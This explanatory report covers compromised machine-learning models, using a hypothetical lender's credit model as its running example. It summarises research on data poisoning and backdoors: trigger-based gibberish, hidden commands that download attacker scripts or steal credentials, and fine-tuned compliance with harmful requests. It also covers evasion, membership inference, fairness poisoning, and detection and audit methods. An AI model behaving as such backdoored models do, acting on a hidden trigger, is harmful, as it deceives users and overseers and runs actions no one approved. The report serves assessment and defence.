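# Compromised Model Integrity and Its Effects on Fairness, Evasion and Privacy

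## What model integrity is and what depends on it

A machine-learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples. A developer writes code that runs through a set of training records and adjusts many numbers, called weights, until the program's outputs fit those records. Anyone who can change the records, the code or the weights can change what the program does, often without changing anything users can see. *Model integrity* means that a model's data, code and weights are those its owner approved. A *compromised model* is one that has lost its integrity by any means.

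A hypothetical lender wants to predict which applicants will repay. It downloads a *pre-trained model*, one that another party has already trained, and trains it further on 50,000 records of past loans, a step known as *fine-tuning*. Some of the records come from the lender's own books and the rest from a data supplier. An assessor must now decide whether the lender can rely on the resulting model. The lender did not observe how the supplier collected its data or how the other party trained the original model, and many real firms are in the same position.

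### How a model loses its integrity

There are three main routes:

- *Data poisoning*: someone adds or changes training examples in order to change what the model learns, for instance by slipping invented loans marked "repaid" into the supplier's file.
- Altered weights: someone edits the numbers themselves, or quietly retrains the model, before the lender downloads it.
- Altered training code: someone changes the program that does the training, or one of the open-source libraries on which it relies.

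Any of these can plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a chosen signal, the *trigger*. For example, the lender's model might work normally except that it approves any application for exactly 7,313 pounds, whatever else the form contains.

In the definition, "approved" means more than accepted for use. The lender paid for the supplier's file and loaded it, but it approved only genuine loan histories. If somebody doctored the file before the sale, the model is compromised even though the file matches, byte for byte, what the lender received. The definition also assumes there is a record of what the owner approved, since an assessor would otherwise have nothing to compare the model with.

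Compromise differs from ordinary error. If the lender's own staff spent years refusing creditworthy applicants from one district, a model trained on their decisions will probably refuse them too. That model is unfair, but its integrity is intact. Compromise also differs from drift, in which the world stops matching the training data, as when a recession changes who can repay. The *Executive Summary* (2023) of the risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warns that training data can change unexpectedly over time, affecting trustworthiness in ways that are hard to understand. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, excludes design flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

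The same division is starting to appear in advice on responding to AI incidents. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers both cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering guidance with one part on attacks and possibly a second on the other harms.

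In practice, it is hard to tell a compromised model from one that has drifted or learned an old prejudice. A jump in refusals from one district looks the same whether the cause is prejudice, a factory closure or a poisoned file, so the assessor has to examine the history of the data as well as the model's behaviour. Retraining, the usual remedy for drift, can also give an attacker a way to corrupt the model. Intrusion detectors in industrial plants need regular retraining because the plants' normal signals change over time. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which the attacker imitates the signals of corrupted sensors while the detector is retraining, so that the detector later misses the real attack.

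Few cases of poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory. In 2016 Microsoft took its Twitter chatbot Tay offline within a day because users had poisoned it through conversation. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues (2025) add a case at VirusTotal, a service that classifies malware, but still consider such attacks difficult to mount because the attacker needs some control over training. All these systems kept learning from whatever strangers sent them. The lender's model does not learn while in use, but outsiders could still poison it through the purchased records and the downloaded weights.

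### What NIST asks of a trustworthy system

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is a common reference for what "trustworthy" means. Its chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) lists seven properties. The table summarizes each and gives an invented example of how a compromised credit model could fall short of it.

| Property | Meaning | Failure in a compromised credit model |
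|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Evidence shows that the system meets the needs of its intended use, and it keeps performing as required | Invented loans teach it the wrong default rates |
| Safe | It does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment | It approves debts that cost borrowers their homes |
| Secure and resilient | It keeps its confidentiality, integrity and availability, and recovers from adverse events | A trigger gets chosen applicants approved |
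| Accountable and transparent | People can obtain information about the system and its outputs that suits their role | The lender's documents describe data that the model did not learn from |
| Explainable and interpretable | People can understand how it reached an output and what the output means | The stated reasons for an approval omit the trigger |
| Privacy-enhanced | It safeguards anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their information | Outsiders can find out whose records it learned from |
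| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers address harmful bias and discrimination | It refuses sound applicants from one group |

In this scheme, integrity is part of only one characteristic, security. The right-hand column suggests that this understates the importance of integrity, since unauthorised change can damage all seven characteristics. But a model can keep its integrity and still be inaccurate or unfair, and NIST considers a highly secure but unfair system undesirable. NIST also describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", which is a good argument against averaging the seven into one score.

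An assessor who cites the framework should give the version, because NIST is revising version 1.0. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Version 1.0 includes the fairness property, but it is unclear how much of that property's wording will remain after the revision.

### What attackers are after

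The framework describes what a system should be like, while Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the attacker's goal. An attack on *availability* prevents timely and reliable use of the system, for example by poisoning it until it is wrong about everything. An attack on *integrity* makes the system produce the outputs the attacker wants. An attack on *privacy* extracts restricted information about the training data or the model itself. For generative systems, which produce content such as text or images, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, *misuse*, in which the attacker gets around the developers' protections against harmful uses. The lender's model only predicts repayment, so misuse in this sense does not apply to it.

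Poisoning that targets availability usually shows up in standard measures of accuracy, because it degrades the model's performance overall. Poisoning that targets integrity typically changes the outcome for only a small set of chosen inputs. A credit model that scores well on the lender's ordinary test set may therefore still be compromised, since a competent saboteur would expect it to pass that test.

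The taxonomy uses "integrity" more broadly than the definition above. It counts as an integrity violation any deliberate interference that makes a system's predictions serve an adversary's purpose, even if the attacker only feeds the model a deceptive input and nobody alters the model itself. Under the narrower definition, such an input does not compromise the model's integrity. Since June 2025, NIST's web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has carried a notice of an error on the first page of the taxonomy's index, so it is worth checking attacks listed there against the main text.

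### Deceptive inputs and leaking records

*Evasion* means changing an input while the model is in use so that the model gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*. Suppose the lender approves any score of 600 or more, and an applicant correctly scores 594. She owes 4,800 pounds on a card with a limit of 5,000, and she moves half the debt to a second card with the same limit. Her total debt is unchanged, but the model's input for her most heavily used card falls from 96% of its limit to 48%, and her score rises to 607. The main defence, *adversarial training*, is to train the model on adversarial examples paired with the correct answers. This usually makes the model somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

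*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This alone can be damaging. If the supplier's records came from clients of a debt-advice service, someone who learns that a neighbour's record is among them also learns that the neighbour sought help with debt.

The simplest attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe uses the model's loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the actual outcome. Suppose the neighbour repaid, and the model had given this a probability of 0.97. A common formula for the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 0.03. If the average loss over the training records is 0.10, the attacker guesses that the neighbour was in the training data because his loss is below the average.

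That guess may be wrong, because some people are easy to predict and the model might have given him 0.96 without training on his record. The relevant measure is *memorisation*, the degree to which a model's output on a record depends on that record having been in the training data. To estimate it, a tester trains *shadow models*, some with the record and some without, and compares their outputs. If the models trained without his record give him about 0.80, then 0.97 is evidence that the record was in the training data.

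Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such an attack. An attack that is certain and correct about 1% of people, and guesses at random for everyone else, is right only 50.5% of the time, yet it exposes 500 people among the lender's 50,000 records. Testers therefore prefer the *true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate*, which is the share of real members an attack identifies while mislabeling only a stated small share of non-members as members. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack may mislabel 10 of every 10,000 non-members.

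*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much any single training record can change the trained model's behaviour. Write M for a training procedure that includes some randomness, D for a dataset, and D′ for the same dataset with one record added or removed. The procedure is differentially private with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S].

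When ε is 0.69, the factor e^ε is about 2. If training without the neighbour's record produces a model that approves a certain test application in 10 out of 100 runs, training with the record can produce such a model in at most 20. Someone who starts at even odds on whether the neighbour's record was in the data can reach at most two-to-one odds by studying the finished model. A looser form of the definition adds a second parameter, δ, a small probability that the limit fails.

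Calling a system differentially private guarantees little by itself, because the strength of the protection depends on ε. Vassilev and colleagues note that the 2020 US Census release used an ε of 19.61. At that value, one person's data could change the probability of a given output by a factor of up to about 330 million. Real leakage can be far smaller than this worst-case limit, so they recommend also measuring it with trial attacks. Differential privacy also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model.

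### Why privacy depends on integrity

The taxonomy's diagram of attacks on predictive systems shows integrity and privacy as separate circles, and its index lists no form of poisoning under privacy for those systems. Computer security researchers have long treated the two as connected. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) calls it a central tenet of the field that nobody can have privacy without integrity, and one of its examples is the padding-oracle attack on encrypted messages.

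A common encryption method cuts a message into blocks of, say, 16 bytes. To decrypt a block, a server undoes the cipher, then combines each resulting byte with the matching byte of the previous encrypted block. This operation, exclusive-or (written ⊕), cancels itself out when applied twice. Messages rarely fill the last block, so the sender adds padding in a fixed pattern: one byte of value 1, two bytes of value 2, and so on. A poorly designed server returns a distinct error when the padding is malformed.

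An eavesdropper has an encrypted message but no key. She changes the last byte of the block before the one she wants to read, sends the result to the server, and checks for a padding error, trying up to 256 values. When the error disappears, the final decrypted byte is almost certainly 1. Suppose this happens at the value 122. Then the byte before it was combined with the previous block was 122 ⊕ 1 = 123. The original byte in the previous block was 60, so the true byte of the message is 123 ⊕ 60 = 71, the code for the letter G. She then aims for two bytes of value 2 to recover the next letter to the left, and can finish the block in at most about 4,000 requests. She can read the message without breaking the cipher because she can modify it and see how the server responds. An integrity check prevents this by making the server reject any altered message before it looks at the padding.

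Like that server, the lender's model answers queries, and its answers depend on records that the person asking cannot see. A supplier who can write into the training file may be able to read other people's entries in it. Tramèr and colleagues proved that this is possible for one simple kind of classifier and demonstrated it on neural networks.

The tenet is too strong, though, as a universal law for machine learning. Tramèr and colleagues themselves point out that differential privacy protects a person's record in any dataset, including a poisoned one. But the guarantee comes from the training procedure, so a saboteur who removes the randomness from the code also removes the guarantee. With differential privacy, the lender still depends on integrity, but less on that of records from strangers and more on that of code it can inspect, which seems a good trade.

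### What the lender's assessor must ask

A US bank in the lender's position would also have to satisfy its supervisor. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026) has given its examiners a framework for banks' use of AI, including in credit decisions. Its components cover data governance, outside vendors, testing and independent challenge. An ordinary credit model is neither generative nor agentic (able to act on its own), and for such models a footnote refers to the principles in OCC Bulletin 2026-13.

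Whatever the regulator requires, the assessor has to establish which copy of the model is being assessed, and where it came from, before measuring anything, because every measurement describes one particular copy. A model that appears unaltered still needs the remaining checks, since an intact model can also be unfair, easy to fool or prone to leaking private data.

1. Has anyone altered the data, the code or the weights, including the downloaded ones?
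2. Does the model treat groups of applicants unfairly, for instance by the *statistical parity difference*, the gap between two groups in the rate of favourable decisions?
3. How small a change to an application is enough to fool it?
4. Could poisoned records in the supplier's file expose the records of other people?
5. Could an altered pre-trained model leak the loan records that the lender used for fine-tuning?
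6. Do any of these harms make the others worse?
7. Which defences reduce them without creating a new weakness?
8. Can the lender repair the model, and what evidence would justify trusting it again?

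## Checking whether a model has been altered

Many parties handled the lender's model before the assessor saw it, and the assessor's first job is to list them. An assessor who knows which of them had write access to the data, code and weights can tell which records to request and which tests are worth running.

### Who could have changed it

*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists two ways to compromise a model besides poisoned data and altered weights: a tampered *adapter* (a small file of weight changes that users download and merge into a model) and a commercial service that fine-tunes models on customers' data. Models can also be compromised before fine-tuning, according to *Token by Token, Compromised* (Braun, Grebe and colleagues, 2026), through data developers scrape from the web, training they outsource, and ready-made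 weights they download from public sites.

The table follows the lender's chain in order. Several of its records are *hashes*, short fingerprints of a file's contents that change if even one byte of the file is altered.

| Point in the chain | Who can write to it | Record that should exist | What a missing record means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected data | Loan staff, database administrators, and applicants through their own forms | An access log and a dated copy of the records used in training | The lender cannot tell a later edit from an original entry |
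| Bought data | The supplier, the supplier's own sources, and anyone who handles the file on the way | The origin of each batch, and a hash sent separately from the file | Nobody can trace a suspicious loan back to a real borrower |
| Pre-trained weights | The original trainer, anyone who repackages the weights, and anyone who controls the download account | The exact version, the publisher's signature, and a description of the training data | The assessor cannot say which model the lender started from |
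| Fine-tuning | The lender's data scientists, and any contractor or cloud service that runs the job | Settings, random seed, and hashes of everything that went in and came out | Nobody can repeat the run and compare the results |
| Training code | The lender's developers, and the maintainers of every library the code uses | A version history and a list of exact library versions with their hashes | A malicious library may have run once and left no trace |
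| Stored model file | System administrators and automated deployment accounts | A signature made straight after training and checked at every load | The model in use may differ from the one the testers examined |

When a record is missing, the assessor can't rule out tampering at that point, even if the paperwork elsewhere is good. But the gap is not evidence of tampering, since firms lose logs and many honest publishers never kept any.

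Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) note in *SilentCall* that third parties quickly repackage popular models into compressed versions, which many people run instead of the originals. Whoever compresses a model can retrain it first, so a lender that downloaded a compressed copy needs a record from the repackager as well as from the original publisher.

Two documented attacks reached users through training code. In December 2022, PyTorch's maintainers reported that someone had uploaded a malicious package to Python's public index under the name of a component that the nightly test builds of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, needed. For about five days, people who installed those builds on Linux with the standard installer got the malicious package, which copied system details and files, including login keys, off their machines. In December 2024, attackers broke into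 the automated publishing process of Ultralytics, which makes a library for image-recognition models, and released versions of the library that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

Neither PyTorch's notice nor the Python index's analysis of the Ultralytics attack reported any change to model weights. The attackers wanted credentials and computing power. But their code ran with the user's permissions, which on most machines would have let it rewrite a weights file or a training set. If the lender's logs show one of the affected versions on a machine, the assessor should treat every model trained on that machine in that period as unverified.

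### How few poisoned examples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives good reason to take contamination seriously even when it is a tiny share of the training data. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each main model was trained on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

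The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the output (roughly, how unpredictable the text is) with and without the trigger. Text was visibly damaged at a rise of 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

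In experiments closer to the lender's situation, the same team fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. How often the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviour more complex than producing gibberish. The team also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first round of training survives the later rounds that turn a raw model into a product. In a related experiment, where the trigger made the model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

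Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to four billion weights on 100 billion tokens. They poisoned only this pretraining data, then used clean data to turn the models into assistants that type commands into a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the assistants write a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned and the trigger was file paths containing a particular company's name, the largest model wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string planted in material the assistant reads. With far less poison, 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts. This last result comes from a single training run.

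So a backdoor can survive clean training, and the company that trained the lender's starting model may itself have been the victim. But "250 documents can poison any model" is a poor summary of the evidence. Ten times that number, 2,500 documents, gained the attacker very little, and the 92.7% result took about half a million documents, if they were of similar length.

Results from fine-tuning vary just as much:

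- *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for making a model comply with harmful requests. It held for training sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and for models of one and eight billion weights.
- Pallakonda and colleagues did 161 fine-tuning runs to plant a hidden command that steals credentials. Nothing took hold below 750 poisoned examples, even where those 750 made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000.
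- *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found that a larger base model needed fewer poisoned examples than a smaller one, though with only one to four runs per setting. For the larger model, the step from failure to success came somewhere between 3 and 15 examples.

The idea that the count matters more than the share has held up reasonably well in these replications, but the count needed has differed between behaviours. Chance also matters near the threshold, where four of Pallakonda's runs that differed only in their random seed produced backdoors that fired on between 23% and 99.7% of triggered requests.

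It is also unclear whether larger models are more vulnerable. Hu's attack grew stronger with model size. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) used planted public discussions to make models prefer one named thing over another. After instruction tuning (fine-tuning on examples of requests and good answers), the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, but the largest two kept under 15%. One possible explanation for the difference between the attacks is that instruction tuning keeps correcting a general preference but may never affect behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Nobody has compared the two attacks directly.

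Adding clean data can make poisoned data more effective, which complicates the rule about counts. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on those lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. They suggest that training can't separate the name from the task when every list is poisoned, and that the clean lists provide the contrast the model needs to learn that the name matters.

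The effect also occurs outside language models. In a test on a small classifier of handwritten digits, the team gave 500 training digits a white patch and the false label 7. The classifier then labelled 9.8% of patched test digits other than 7s as 7, and 60.5% when the training set also included 9,000 clean digits. If the lender screens the supplier's file by training a trial model on that file alone, the trial model could behave perfectly, but the backdoor could become active once the lender's own honest records are added. Any trial should therefore use the full training mixture.

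### What a hash or signature proves

If the hash of the lender's file matches the hash of the publisher's file, the two files are the same. This check helps only if the lender got the publisher's hash by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash listed next to it. A digital signature solves this problem by tying the hash to a key or an identity that the attacker doesn't control.

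In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. The tool hashes every file in a model, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. Anyone who later loads the model can check that the expected party signed it and that no file has changed since.

A valid signature proves only that the file has not changed since the key holder signed it. If the lender trains a model on a doctored file and then signs the model, the signature will verify even if the model contains a backdoor. The same is true of code. The first malicious versions of Ultralytics came out of the project's genuine publishing process, so a signature made by that process would also have verified. An assessor should ask who signed, when, and what they had checked beforehand.

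Signed records of the training run allow a stronger check. If the lender kept the data, code, settings and random seed, someone can repeat the fine-tuning and compare the two models. A match shows that the stored model came from this data and code and wasn't altered afterward, but it doesn't show that the data was free of tampering. A mismatch is harder to interpret, since ordinary differences between processors can also change the final weights slightly.

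### Looking for the alteration itself

Records can only show where a model came from, so the assessor also has to examine the data and the model. Standard benchmarks are little help in detecting alterations. After the first stage of training, Hu's poisoned four-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

Screening the data works best when the assessor looks for a feature that the poisoned records share, because a backdoor needs one for the model to learn as a trigger. In the lender's case, a tally of loan amounts would turn up 50 loans for exactly 7,313 pounds, every one marked "repaid". If one genuine borrower in ten defaults, the chance that 50 genuine loans would all be repaid is about 1 in 200. The tally fails if the trigger is a combination of several fields, or if the attacker wanted to spoil the model's accuracy and used no trigger.

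More formal screening has a similar limit. *RPP* (2026) guarantees detection of a poisoned example only when its trigger changes the input by more than a certain amount, although the paper argues that smaller triggers rarely work. For text, the attacker can also make the poison look ordinary. Hu's most effective documents read like routine technical notes that happen to mention the trigger and the command together.

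Searching a finished model for a backdoor trigger can give investigators a lead without proving that the backdoor exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model that repeats a hostile sentence whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment first, but none of them set off the backdoor.

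Pallakonda and colleagues got direct evidence of poisoning without knowing the trigger. They raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's output is, and gave the models ordinary prompts. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models produced the malicious command on about 2% to 4% of prompts, while a clean comparison model never did so in 12,000 trials. However, the researchers recognised the command because they had written it. An assessor would need a way to recognise a bad output without knowing in advance what it looks like.

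Other methods inspect the model's internals. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that flagged every backdoored model in the study. It also flagged two of the six clean models, because their training used a quarter of the usual learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). After the researchers rescaled the measurements, the statistic flagged none of the clean models and still caught every backdoored one. This is encouraging, but six clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still pass six clean models in a row about one time in 20.

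Scanning a model for tampering is harder without a clean reference model. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner of this kind on three backdoored models and five clean ones. It rated clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies it could not link to any harmful action. During development, a harmless tutorial on text encoding caused a false alarm.

A clean reference model makes the comparison easier but not decisive. Pallakonda's team trained a twin of each poisoned model on the same conversations without the poison. The smaller poisoned model's weights moved 2.20 times as far from their starting point as its twin's, and the larger model's moved 1.46 times as far. The team also compared *activations*, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to an answer. Those ratios were only 1.04 and 1.20, so an assessor could hardly have told the smaller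 model from its twin by this measure. Building a twin also requires the publisher's true training recipe, which a dishonest publisher has a strong incentive to misstate.

A model can also be monitored while it is in use. Many language models run alongside a small "draft" model that predicts the next words to save time. *SpecGuard* (2026) raises an alarm when the main model rejects unusually many of these predictions, since a clean draft model will not predict the backdoor's output. Only 0.0% to 0.3% of triggered queries looked normal, and false alarms came mostly from very short answers. If the draft model has the same backdoor, though, its predictions will match the main model's output and the alarm may never sound. For assistants that issue commands, Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs. Among 10,007 commands, it caught every malicious one with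 a false-alarm rate of 1.73%, but the malicious ones were all copies of a single command.

None of these figures comes from a credit model, and several of the methods make sense only for models that write text. A credit model is easier to test in one respect, because it has few inputs. An assessor can take a refused application and try every whole-pound amount from 1 to 25,000. These 25,000 queries would take a few minutes and expose the 7,313-pound trigger. If the trigger also requires a particular age in months, which has about 700 possible values, the number of queries rises to 17.5 million. A third field makes an exhaustive search impractical. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable by any practical test.

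A model that passes one test may still have been altered by an attack that only a different test would catch. Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another.

### Auditing the lender's records

Suppose 50 of the lender's 50,000 training records (0.1%) are forged. In the fine-tuning experiments on language models, some backdoors needed about that many examples, some needed 15 or fewer, and others needed hundreds. The assessor draws 1,000 records at random and checks each one.

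The sample is 2% of the data, so the assessor should expect it to include 2% of 50 forged records, or one. The chance of drawing none at all is

(49,950 ÷ 50,000) × (49,949 ÷ 49,999) × … × (48,951 ÷ 49,001) ≈ 0.364,

with one factor for each of the 1,000 draws. More than a third of such audits would find nothing because they had drawn nothing.

| Forged records among the 50,000 | Expected in a sample of 1,000 | Chance that the sample has none |
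|---|---|---|
| 15 (0.03%) | 0.3 | 74% |
| 50 (0.1%) | 1 | 36% |
| 250 (0.5%) | 5 | 0.6% |
| 750 (1.5%) | 15 | Less than one in a million |

The assessor needs to sample about 2,900 records to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of 50 forged ones. A smaller sample may be enough if it is drawn from the records most likely to be forged. If the supplier provided 20,000 of the records and the lender trusts its own, 1,000 draws from the supplier's file would include 2.5 forged records on average, with about an 8% chance of missing them all. Sampling only the supplier's file does not help if the forger works for the lender.

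All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises a forged record on sight, which is optimistic because an invented loan can have a plausible income, amount and outcome. If the reviewer spots only half of the forged records, the chance that an audit of 1,000 records finds none rises from 36% to about 60%. Reviewers should therefore trace each sampled loan to something outside the file, such as a bank statement or a signed agreement, even if that means checking 3,000 records carefully instead of skimming 50,000.

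### Which conclusions the evidence allows

The assessor can reach one of three conclusions, and it helps to reach one for each point in the chain before judging the whole model.

*Shown altered* requires evidence that someone else can check: a file that doesn't match its signed hash and for which nobody can produce an approval, or sampled loans that have no borrower. A scanner's warning is not enough, because scanners have often flagged clean models. A strange jump in the model's decisions at 7,313 pounds is not enough either, unless the assessor finds the training records that caused it or shows that a model trained without them lacks the jump. If one point is altered, the whole model is compromised.

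*Not shown altered* means that the records are complete, the hashes and signatures match, and reasonable tests found nothing. No audit can show that the data is clean, so the assessor should report this result along with what the tests could have missed. A lender can use a finding such as "We traced 2,900 random records and found no forgeries; had there been 50, we would have missed them all about one time in 20."

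*Cannot be known* is the right answer when a record is missing and no test can replace it. The lender's downloaded weights may well get this answer, because the assessor cannot inspect the text or loans that another firm used years ago, and tests for hidden behaviour are too weak to replace that inspection. If one point is unknown and no other point is shown to be altered, the answer for the whole model is also *cannot be known*, however good the rest of the file looks. The lender must then either start again from weights with a better history or keep the model and limit what it is allowed to decide.

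## Testing for unfair decisions

An assessor can measure unfairness without knowing whether anyone has altered the model. The assessor needs the model's decisions on a set of applications and each applicant's group. Lenders often don't record race or religion. Guessing them from names and addresses adds errors, which the assessor should mention when reporting the results.

### Two measures of the gap

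Write Ŷ for the model's decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse), Y for the true outcome (1 for repay, 0 for default) and S for the applicant's group (1 or 0). The statistical parity difference, in the form that Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, use, is

SPD = |P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0)|.

This is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, and it takes no account of who would have repaid. The *equalised odds difference* does. It compares the groups' approval rates among people who would repay, then among people who would default, and takes the larger gap:

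EOD = max over y ∈ {0, 1} of |P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0)|.

Both measures run from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percentage points.

Suppose the lender tests its model on 1,200 applications with known outcomes, 1,000 from a larger group and 200 from a smaller one. It then retrains the model with a new batch of data from the supplier and repeats the test. Decisions for the larger group stay the same.

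| | Larger group | Smaller group, before | Smaller group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, of those who would repay | 560 of 700 (80%) | 96 of 120 (80%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
| Approved, of those who would default | 40 of 300 (13.3%) | 14 of 80 (17.5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Approved, of everyone | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Correct decisions | 820 of 1,000 (82%) | 162 of 200 (81%) | 130 of 200 (65%) |

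The statistical parity difference grows from 5 percentage points to 25. The equalised odds difference grows from about 4 points to 30. The first figure is the gap among people who would default, and the second is the gap among people who would repay. At least 40 of the 1,200 decisions changed, and possibly more, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. The assessor should therefore compare the two models' decisions applicant by applicant.

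With 200 people in the smaller group, chance can move the measured gap by about 7 points either way. The original 5-point gap may therefore be due to chance, but the 25-point gap is far too large for that. If the group had only 20 people, the margin would be about 22 points, and a serious gap could go unnoticed.

Both formulas also drop the sign of the difference, so if a model used to favour one group by 5 points and now favours the other by 5, neither figure changes. The assessor should therefore always state which group is ahead. Some assessors divide the approval rates instead of subtracting them. *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness* (Solans, Biggio and Castillo, 2020) takes as its starting point the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline under which the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. The lender's model passes before the new batch (55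 ÷ 60 = 0.92) and fails after it (35 ÷ 60 = 0.58).

Equalised odds is hard to measure in lending because a lender learns whether the people it approved repaid, but rarely learns whether the people it refused would have. The assessor can check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, or persuade the lender to approve a small random sample of them. Without such data, the measure describes only the kind of people lenders have accepted in the past.

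### Why accuracy can hide the damage

In the table, the model's accuracy for the smaller group falls by 16 points. Its overall accuracy falls only from 81.8% to 79.2%, because that group makes up a sixth of the test and a sixth of 16 is about 2.7. If the group made up 2% of applicants, the same damage would lower overall accuracy by 0.3 points, which could be mistaken for the ordinary difference between two training runs.

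Training weights groups by size too, because a model learns by reducing its average loss over all the records. Doing badly on a small group raises that average only slightly. A small group also has fewer genuine records to outweigh false ones. Suppose the lender's 50,000 past loans include 8,000 to the smaller group, and one borrower in ten defaulted in each group. A saboteur who adds 2,000 invented defaults to the smaller group raises its apparent default rate from 10% to 28%. Adding them to the larger group instead would raise its rate only to about 14%.

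Removing group membership from the application form does not solve the problem, because a postcode or type of job can stand in for it. The false defaults train the model to associate default with whatever features the smaller group tends to share. This tilts the model's *decision boundary*, the line between applications it approves and those it refuses. Many applicants are already close to that line, so a slight tilt can change their outcomes. In a two-feature example from Solans and colleagues, a slight tilt increased both refusals in the disadvantaged group and approvals in the other.

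### Poisoning that widens the gap

The attack that Solans and colleagues published in 2020 adjusts one invented record at a time. A program trains a model with the record included and measures how unequally the model treats a separate set of people. It then computes a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the record would make the treatment more unequal, changes the record in that direction and repeats the process. Every value stays within the range found in real records, so a simple check for impossible entries does not detect the invented record.

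They tested the attack on sets of 2,000 synthetic records and on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,167 offenders in Broward County, Florida, which researchers use to predict who will be rearrested within two years. On the synthetic data, the gap between groups widened in every setting, especially where the groups already differed most. An attacker who could see neither the model nor its training data could still do harm by developing the attack on a similar model. But on COMPAS, that attacker's results became erratic above about 20% poisoned data, and accuracy fell enough to reveal the attack. An ordinary poisoning attack aimed at accuracy harmed fairness much less, which suggests that a widening gap is not just a side effect of bad data.

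On the synthetic data, the privileged group received many more undeserved favourable decisions, while wrongful refusals in the disadvantaged group fell slightly. An assessor who counted only wrongful refusals in that group would have missed the attack.

Poisoned data can make a model unfair even when it was trained to be fair. Van, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Fair Machine Learning*, attacked models whose training kept the gap between groups below a set limit. The limit applies to the training data, poison included, so a model can satisfy it there and still treat real people unequally. They built the poison in three ways, by choosing the genuine records that do the most harm, reversing some of the outcomes, and changing one yes-or-no entry per record. In the main experiments on COMPAS, with race as the group, they added about 211 poisoned records to 2,111 clean ones.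 In a smaller set of tests on Adult, a dataset of 48,842 people, with gender as the group, the gap generally widened and accuracy fell as they added more poison.

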